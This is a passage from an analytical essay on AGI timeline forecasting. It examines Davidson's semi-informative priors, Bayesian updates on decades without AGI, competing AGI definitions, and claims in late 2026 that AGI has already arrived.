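Japan's 644 topics cover 27 fields, and most have little in common with AGI, so forecasters interested in AGI tend to choose smaller classes. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is a detailed attempt at this, and its reasoning is easy to check because Davidson publishes every input.

In late 2026, Davidson's report is useful for its method but not as a forecast, because its estimates answer a narrow question. Davidson asked what someone should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody had built AGI. The evidence stops at the end of 2020 and excludes what AI systems can do. On that basis, his central estimates were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

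### Davidson's model

The model treats each year of serious research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of success in the first year and decide how quickly to lower that estimate as years pass without success.

Davidson uses "virtual successes" to set how much each year without AGI lowers the estimated chance of AGI in the next year. One virtual success in 100 pretend years of research, observed before real research began, gives a first-year chance of 1/100. Each real year without AGI counts as another failure, so after 70 years the chance for the next year is 1/170. Ten virtual successes in 1,000 pretend years also give a first-year chance of 1/100, but 70 failures lower it only to 1/107, because more virtual successes represent more confidence about how hard AGI is. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

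With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1/N, the model gives:

chance of no AGI in the first n years = (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + n)

In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of 1/100 implies a 50% chance of AGI within 99 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for people who know nothing about a subject, sets the first-year chance at 1/2. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, which is absurd. Davidson uses reference classes to find a more sensible first-year chance.

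In a LessWrong discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, one commenter argued that a "first trial" at AGI isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability, which would make the whole method useless. Taken literally, the objection is right, since nobody was about to build AGI in 1957. But Davidson mostly chooses the first-year chance by asking what it implies over 50 or 100 years. A value of 1/300 implies a 25% chance in the first century, which is a claim people can debate.

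The unit causes confusion. Epoch AI's version of the guide (2022) gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is actually 1/300, which implies a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who entered 4% as the first-year chance would get about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

### The four classes

Davidson says in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the work, that he wanted some classes that favour high probabilities and some that favour low ones.

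| Reference class | Source of the estimate | First-year chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | 11 past successes | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | A limit on how many can plausibly arrive per decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
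| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least |

The reference class with the most weight has the worst selection problem. Davidson reports 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. The supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists ten and gives a mean of 78 years. The figures agree if the DNA entry counts twice, once for understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related (1957) and once for gene editing and rapid sequencing (2020). The times then range from 15 years for the atom bomb to 148 for steam power.

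The list's criterion for arrival changes from one entry to the next. The atom bomb counts as having arrived with the first bomb, but steam is measured from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when it supplied 80% of US power. By the standard used for the bomb, steam had arrived before 1712. Two other entries, the periodic table and the standard model of particle physics, aren't technologies. Nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, since physicists had yet to discover most of what it describes. These problems make the list a poor sample of its own class, even without considering the failures.

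Davidson acknowledges in the supplement that he chose the examples because they had succeeded, and that many failed research efforts are missing. He would have preferred to collect the success rate of fields with ambitious goals. Instead he divides the first-year chance by three, from about 1/100 to 1/300. The factor of three is a judgement, because a list of successes can't be used to work out how many failures are missing.

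Lowering the first-year chance is also an odd way to correct for technologies that never arrived. It makes AGI slower but still certain in the end. Suppose instead that a third of ambitious projects have a first-year chance of 1/100 and the rest are impossible. Their average first-year chance is also 1/300, but the long run looks very different:

| Years of effort | Arrived, if every project starts at 1/300 | Arrived, if a third start at 1/100 and the rest never arrive |
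|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 30% |

Davidson accounts separately for the possibility that AGI is impossible, giving it a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his lowest one. He says he set these weights by intuition, and he didn't derive them from any of his four reference classes. They are the only input that doesn't come from history, so the report isn't historical evidence about whether AGI will ever arrive.

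The class of technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 avoids selection on the outcome, because nobody knew the outcomes. Davidson uses it to check his method, which may predict far more breakthroughs than history has ever produced if it gives every ambitious project a good chance. He supposes that scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in ten years. A yearly chance of 1/200 for each would give an average of about 0.5. In the model, a first-year chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century without success, so his limit of 1/100 on the first-year chance suits technologies that people have pursued for about a century.

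No one can calculate a non-arrival rate for a class with no known outcomes. Davidson's limit rests on his guesses about how many such technologies there are and how many will arrive, and he gives very little weight to the exact numbers. To get a rate, someone would have to publish the ten names and check decades later which technologies had arrived.

The other two classes handle failures better than the main one. The research group AI Impacts collected the mathematical conjectures without selecting for difficulty, and kept the unsolved ones in its data. Davidson considers this his best data but his least relevant class, since building AGI probably isn't much like proving a theorem. The class of transformative technologies contains only technologies that arrived, but he divides their number by the amount of technological progress in history rather than by the number of predictions, so he doesn't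 need a list of failures. With two cases in 10,000 years, the result is bound to be rough, but it puts a number on the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic.

Near the end of the report, Davidson suggests collecting predictions of transformative technologies from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy or highly ambitious at the time, and calculating what percentage came true. The result would supply the starting probability that AGI will never arrive, which he had to guess, as long as the compiler didn't choose the predictions from memory.

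### Information technology or physical technology

Albright's raters judged about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar split, with average scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. If AGI belongs with computing and information technologies, the shortfall is about 20% in Albright's study and 13% in Kott and Perconti's. If it belongs with the other group, the shortfall is over about 50% and 35%, respectively. These figures include late arrivals and half-true forecasts, so they overstate the chance that a technology never arrives, but the gap between the groups is still large.

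The obvious reason to class AGI with information technology is that it is software. Once a program works, copying it costs almost nothing. Orbiting cities needed cheap rockets and a reason to live in orbit, and an air taxi needs a type certificate before it can carry paying passengers. If arrival means a working system at a cost comparable to a human's, AGI needs neither customers nor permits to arrive. On this view, Quiggin's comparison of superhuman AI with fusion is poor, because fusion's problems come from hot plasma and expensive machinery.

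The case against starts from Albright's explanation that the trends behind the high score were already visible in 1967. People who predicted cheaper computers were extrapolating a fall in computer prices. Davidson's trends for AI are trends in inputs. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4% in a typical research field, and the computation used for the largest systems was also growing quickly. A forecaster who extrapolates these trends still has to estimate how many researchers and how much computation AGI requires. Rising test scores are a more direct measure of progress towards AGI, provided that the tests cover what AGI has to do.

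AGI also isn't purely informational, because its definition includes a cost that depends on chips and electricity. Someone could write the software despite a shortage of power stations, but the shortage could keep it more expensive than a human worker.

The missed AI forecasts of Simon and Minsky can't settle which group AGI belongs to, because they concern AGI itself and don't show how similar technologies turned out. On balance, AGI seems closer to the information group when the question is whether anyone will ever build it, because most of the obstacles that stop physical technologies come after the point at which AGI would count as built. But the argument about visible trends is strong enough that a forecaster should publish the result for both groups.

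### What 70 years without AGI does to the estimate

A forecaster who starts with some chance that AGI is impossible can update it using Bayes' rule. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, the field had gone 70 years without it, which is some evidence for "never". Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

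If AGI is impossible, the chance of 70 years without it was 100%. If it is possible, and the first-year chance was 1/100 with one virtual success, the chance of 70 years without it was 99 ÷ 169, or 59%. The 70 years without AGI therefore multiply the odds of "never" by 100 ÷ 59, or about 1.7. If the starting probability of "never" was 30%, its odds rise from 3 to 7, or 0.43, to 0.73, which is a probability of 42%.

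| Starting chance of "never" | After 70 years without AGI | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% |
| 30% | 42% | 18% |
| 50% | 63% | 11% |

The last column uses the same model and includes nothing known about today's AI, so only the differences between its rows matter. Raising the starting chance from 10% to 50% cuts the chance of AGI by 2100 by more than half.

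How much the years without AGI raise a forecaster's estimate that it is impossible depends heavily on how soon the forecaster expected it. In an online exchange about the report, Davidson gave an example in which the starting chance of impossibility is 20% and 64 years pass without AGI. He put the new chance at 92% if the remaining 80% follows Laplace's rule, and at 29% if it follows a first-year chance of 1/100. His formula also gives 29% in the second case, but it gives 94% for Laplace's rule. With a first-year chance of 1/1000, it gives 21%.

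Laplace's rule leads to such a high figure because it makes early success very likely. Under it, the chance of 64 failures in a row is only 1/65, so those failures shift most of the probability to AGI being impossible. Strangely, the forecaster who was more hopeful in 1956 ends up less hopeful in 2020, with a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 6%. Davidson treats this as a strong reason to reject first-year chances above 1/20, which seems right. Someone who reports a 90% chance that AGI will never come should check whether the figure reflects AGI's difficulty or only the assumption that it should have been easy.

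The start date also matters. Davidson gives some weight to a start in 2000, around the time when enough computation to run a human brain first became affordable. With that start, only 26 years of failure count, so a 30% starting chance that AGI will never arrive rises to 35% instead of 42%. Counting researchers' work or computation instead of calendar years usually raises the chance more, because so much of both has gone into the field that the lack of AGI is more surprising.

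Davidson's supplement also gives a reason to doubt "never": if AI were a non-starter, we wouldn't expect a serious field to keep working on it for long. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to persist for 70 years with a possible technology as with an impossible one. The odds of "never" then fall by half, and a starting chance of 30% ends at 27%. Nobody knows whether "twice" is right, and alchemists persisted for many centuries. But the example shows that a long wait with continuing effort need not count against a technology.

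### Counting the wait twice

Davidson warns that the starting weights must not already reflect the failure to develop AGI. This error is easy to make with a list of past technologies, because many such lists consist of things people have waited decades for.

In the earlier model, 20% of predicted technologies never arrive and the others take 40 years on average. Of the technologies that haven't arrived after 70 years, 59% never will. A forecaster can get this 59% by starting from the 20% and applying Bayes' rule to the 70-year wait, or by looking only at technologies that haven't arrived after 70 years and finding the share that never do. Both methods are correct. But a forecaster who takes the 59% from the second method and then updates it on AGI's own 70-year wait counts the same evidence twice, which raises the estimate to 89%.

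The share of predicted technologies that never arrive can serve as a starting estimate of the chance that AGI never will, if the list covers everything that people predicted, including the technologies that came quickly. If the list covers only technologies that are still missing, the rate already takes the wait so far into account. ASME's list has this limitation, and so does a comparison with fusion alone.

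The lenient Japanese rate of 31% covers the full list but includes late topics. Using it as the starting chance of "never" therefore treats those topics as impossible, and updating it on the time already spent waiting for AGI magnifies the error. It would be better to try several starting values from zero to 31%. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the updated chance of "never" then ranges from zero to 43%.

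Even without a list of technologies, a forecaster who knows how long AGI has taken may choose a low first-year chance because of it. Davidson has admitted that he may have done this, and that his range would then be too cautious about AGI. The wait also affects the starting value when someone moves AGI out of the information group because Simon and Minsky were wrong, and then updates on the 70 years in which they were wrong.

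### Sceptics, proponents and past technologies

Some of Davidson's reviewers proposed "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", a class that favours the sceptics. Their examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the last has arrived, so the non-arrival rate is 83%. Dropping "cheaply" lowers it to 67%, because physicists can turn lead into gold in minute quantities at enormous cost. AGI's definition also has a cost condition, so keeping the word is fairer. But six examples that came to mind are no better a sample than Clarke's list, and for most of history the people pursuing these ambitions had nothing like a scientific field to support them.

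*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) instead multiplies the probabilities of ten events that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. Its target is AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a higher bar than expensive superhuman AI or cheap AI with uneven abilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance of each event given that the earlier ones have happened. Their estimates range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

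The multiplication is correct, but the result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Ten steps that multiply to 0.4% have an average chance of about 58% each. At 80% each, the product would be 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that anything above 10% requires unreasonably high probabilities. But success at one step is likely to make others more probable, since a working algorithm would attract money for chips and power. A forecaster who doesn't raise the later estimates enough to account for this will get a product that is far too low. The best test would be to apply the method to an old list of predictions, such as Kahn and Wiener's from 1967, by dividing each technology into ten steps and comparing the products with the roughly 45% that came true.

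Even if the 0.4% is right, it says little about "never". The remaining 99.6% includes AGI in 2044. Davidson's own work on technologies with several independent requirements shows how far apart the two questions can be. He supposes that some number of requirements remain unmet after 64 years, and applies Laplace's rule to each:

| Requirements still unmet | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2120 |
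|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Going from one requirement to three divides the chance of AGI by 2036 by about 25, but divides the chance by 2120 by less than three. A long list of requirements is therefore a good argument that AGI won't arrive soon, but a much weaker argument that it will never arrive.

Proponents can point to how seriously organisations are pursuing AGI. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write that over the past decade human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. This puts AGI firmly among the technologies that a serious field is trying to build, unlike most of those predicted in old magazines. Fusion belongs to the same group, since it has also had serious organisations and target dates. Adopting a target is evidence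 of effort, and the organisations that adopt one have reasons to sound confident.

A better argument is that general intelligence already exists. Davidson's supplement calls the human brain an existence proof, as birds were for human flight. Nothing comparable supports teleportation or perpetual motion. The supplement concedes that intelligence might still be impossible in anything non-biological, and the brain also doesn't show that software can match it at no greater cost. Someone who finds the argument convincing has a reason to start with a probability nearer 10% than 30% that AGI will never arrive, and should choose that figure before accounting for the 70 years that AGI has failed to arrive.

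## Whether AGI has already arrived under the same rules

Every estimate so far of the chance that AGI will never arrive assumes that it hasn't arrived already. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two executives suggested that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, stated that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. If they are right, the chance that AGI will never arrive is zero.

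### One rule for AGI and for the list

A forecaster has to score AGI by the same rule that produced the non-arrival rate, whether that rule counted partial or niche use as arrival or required wide adoption.

Judging AGI by a different standard from the listed technologies biases the estimate. By 2009, 31% of the topics in Japan's first survey had not come true even in part, and 66% had not come true in full. A sceptic might argue that today's AI doesn't count because it does only part of what AGI should do, but then take 31% as the chance of "never". That estimate is too low, because the 31% leaves out topics that came true only in part. Someone who would accept a partial AGI but starts from 66% gets an estimate that is too high.

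In 2009, Japan's raters judged that a 1991 topic resembling AGI, AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, had partly come true. Raters who accepted the AI of 2009 would be very unlikely to reject the AI of 2026. The rule behind the 31% requires only partial success, so under that rule AGI has already arrived, and the 31% can't be used to estimate whether it ever will. Kott and Perconti's 19% has the same limitation, because they also counted half-true predictions as successes.

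A forecaster who means complete AGI needs the strict rate, but 66% is too high for a technology that already partly works. It includes the 31% of topics on which nothing had come true. Of the other 69%, about half (35 points) had not come true in full:

35 ÷ 69 = 51%

This 51% is still an upper limit on the share of topics that never fully arrive, since some were only late. It is also rough, because raters used the middle category for vague topics as well as half-finished technologies.

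### How the definition has changed

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky predicted human-level AI long before it was called AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it as the title of a book about machines with general abilities.

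The "general" in "AGI" originally contrasted with "narrow", as in a program that only plays chess. Musser points out that generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and the first large language models were barely articulate even though they were general. Some definitions of AGI still require little or no minimum level of skill. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Today's models meet that definition.

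Four other definitions are more demanding:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy requires human-level performance on virtually any cognitive task, at no more than human cost.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score.
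- ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an evaluation by the organisation behind a series of AI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Each definition is easier to meet than the one before it in some ways and harder in others:

| Definition | Easier because | Harder because |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, after OpenAI | It leaves out physical work, and equalling humans is enough | It covers virtually every cognitive task and limits the cost |
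| Hendrycks and colleagues, after Davidson | It has no cost limit and leaves out specialist expertise | It requires every listed ability, including long-term memory, even if a workaround would do the job |
| ARC Prize, after Hendrycks and colleagues | A system doesn't need to know anything in particular beforehand | It covers any skill a human can learn, and the system must learn it as efficiently |

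The definitions have not simply become looser or stricter. A program that did every office job cheaply, but relied on notes because it couldn't form memories, might meet Davidson's definition of AGI but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A program with all ten abilities in their definition would meet it even if it cost a thousand times a human wage, but it would not meet Davidson's.

On the ten-ability test, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores don't measure how far the models are from AGI. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, and because the total is a sum of the ten results, a model could reach 90% without storing any. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) agrees that the two models don't pass, but notes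 that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it, so a rater would have to decide. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would very likely score higher.

### Arguments that AGI already exists

The most developed argument that AGI has already arrived comes from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, in a comment for the journal *Nature*. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they drop requirements that no human meets, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every field. They also don't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent.

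They then judge machines as we judge one another, using increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first level is passing for human in conversation, which GPT-4.5 did 73% of the time in a 2025 experiment. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, which leading models had also achieved. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The four conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too.

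There is now some evidence for the third level too. AGI Society reports that OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an unreleased model produced the proof and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society adds that a rater can't credit one system with what another did. Doing so would be the same error as accepting separate components in place of Heinlein's radar net.

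*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters here because they argue that speed, efficiency and profitability are not part of intelligence, while Davidson's definition of AGI includes cost. Chen and colleagues could be entirely right about intelligence even if AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, objects to comparing AI with randomly chosen people, because employers hire specialists. A model that beats a random person at mathematics or law may still be a poor substitute for a mathematician or a lawyer. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme for levels of AGI compares AI with skilled adults, and its 2025 update rated current systems "emerging" but not yet "competent". Todd also listed things that models did worse than almost all humans, including managing projects for more than a couple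 of days and dealing with scammers. He wrote before GPT-6, and part of the list is out of date. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for several days on tasks that span different occupations.

Another argument is that AGI arrived with language models themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters language can attempt almost anything. Musser reports replies from two early advocates of AGI. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection concerns learning efficiency, so it counts against AGI having arrived under ARC Prize's definition but has little bearing on Davidson's.

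The consultancy Forrester took the most disciplined approach. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), it scored Astra against a definition it had published 13 months earlier and left unchanged. Astra qualified as AGI, but only at the first of four stages. However, a definition fixed in advance can still set the threshold too low.

Huxiu argues, unconvincingly, that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because its arrival would end the dispute. People can ride in a driverless taxi today and still argue about whether it counts as driverless if it gets remote help.

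### Contracts and prediction markets

OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to define AGI, because its arrival would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI stated that revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 they made the payments independent of technological progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

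The profit test resembles Funk's market threshold and has the same weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. A general system that ran at a loss would fail the test.

Some prediction markets depend on announcements instead. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to state officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and "near-AGI" isn't enough. The market gave this a 73% chance before 2031. The other 27% is not the chance that AGI never arrives, partly because the deadline is close and a company can build AGI without announcing it, or announce it without having built it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires only that OpenAI announce it has attained AGI, with no rule about phrasing.

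Under the rules of a market listed by Struct, an announcement by OpenAI's "official representative" also counts. Brockman, as president, presumably qualifies, but he spoke for himself and welcomed people to "the AGI era" without stating that OpenAI had created AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that OpenAI had made no official declaration. A slightly stronger statement from Brockman could have changed the answer, even with the same model.

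Wording has already kept one question open. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and its rules list four tests:

1. A version of the Turing test.
2. A language test called the Winograd Schema Challenge.
3. The mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.
4. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

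Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that, by the AI researcher Ethan Mollick's count, only the requirement involving a 1980s Atari game remained unmet in February 2026. In July, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of September 2027. That date is mostly a forecast about the game rather than about AGI. Metaculus' question about a fully general system had a median forecast of November 2030.

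### What current systems can do

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing Davidson's first condition, performance on virtually any cognitive task. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index was published in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is rapid progress for 13 months, but the model still fell short on nearly six projects in ten.

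Astra's results are similarly uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Reliability is another weakness. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The drop is larger for longer work. Huxiu reports that Astra can handle tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

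Waymo's taxis ask for human help about four times per 100 rides. If AGI may ask for help as often, the best models' error rate of 2% to 4% on a single try looks acceptable, but they fail 14% of the questions when they have to be consistent. Errors also differ from requests for help, because the car stops to ask and a model that gives a wrong answer does not.

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. With the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

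The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for over 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains. Astra can therefore match people on this test, but it costs more than they do. AI does many routine tasks for much less than people charge, but Davidson's definition covers virtually all tasks. Low cost is also not enough if the AI's judgement is poor. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 in four months under an AI manager, which fell behind on the rent and approved leave indiscriminately.

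None of these results passes the first threshold, a laboratory demonstration of AGI as Davidson defines it, because none shows a system doing virtually every cognitive task at any price. OpenAI already had a stronger unreleased model in September, so a company could pass this threshold before outsiders heard about it.

AI products are on sale and in wide use, but they do not yet meet Davidson's definition of AGI. Their adoption therefore does not show that AGI has passed the earlier thresholds, as wide use of a technology normally would. They do meet Fisher and Severini's looser definition, and by that definition AGI has passed every threshold up to wide adoption.

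### Which rate matches which definition

Where a definition is already met, the chance of "never" is zero. Where people dispute it, a forecaster can combine the two possibilities:

chance of "never" = chance that the definition is still unmet × chance of "never" if it is unmet

Someone who thinks Chen and colleagues are equally likely to be right or wrong, and who uses 51% if they are wrong, gets about 26%. All the 51% figures below are upper limits.

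| Definition of AGI | Status in late 2026 | Matching non-arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence across a range of tasks (Fisher and Severini) | Met | None, because "never" is impossible |
| The general competence of an individual human (Chen and colleagues) | Disputed | None if gaps are acceptable, otherwise 51% |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unmet by GPT-5, with newer models likely to be closer | 51%, because a partial profile isn't enough |
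| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Unmet, despite Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 | 51%, because success in one kind of task isn't enough |
| Virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost (Davidson) | Unmet | 51%, because neither partial ability nor a costly prototype is enough |
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unmet | 51% or more, because physical technologies arrive less often |
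| Four specific tests (Metaculus's "weakly general" AI) | Unmet in July 2026, with one test left | 51%, because three parts out of four would count as partial |
| About $100 billion in profits (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Unmet when the companies replaced it | Funk's 88% for yearly sales above $10 billion is the nearest |
| An official company announcement (prediction markets) | Disputed, because of Brockman's remarks | None, because lists of technologies don't record announcements |
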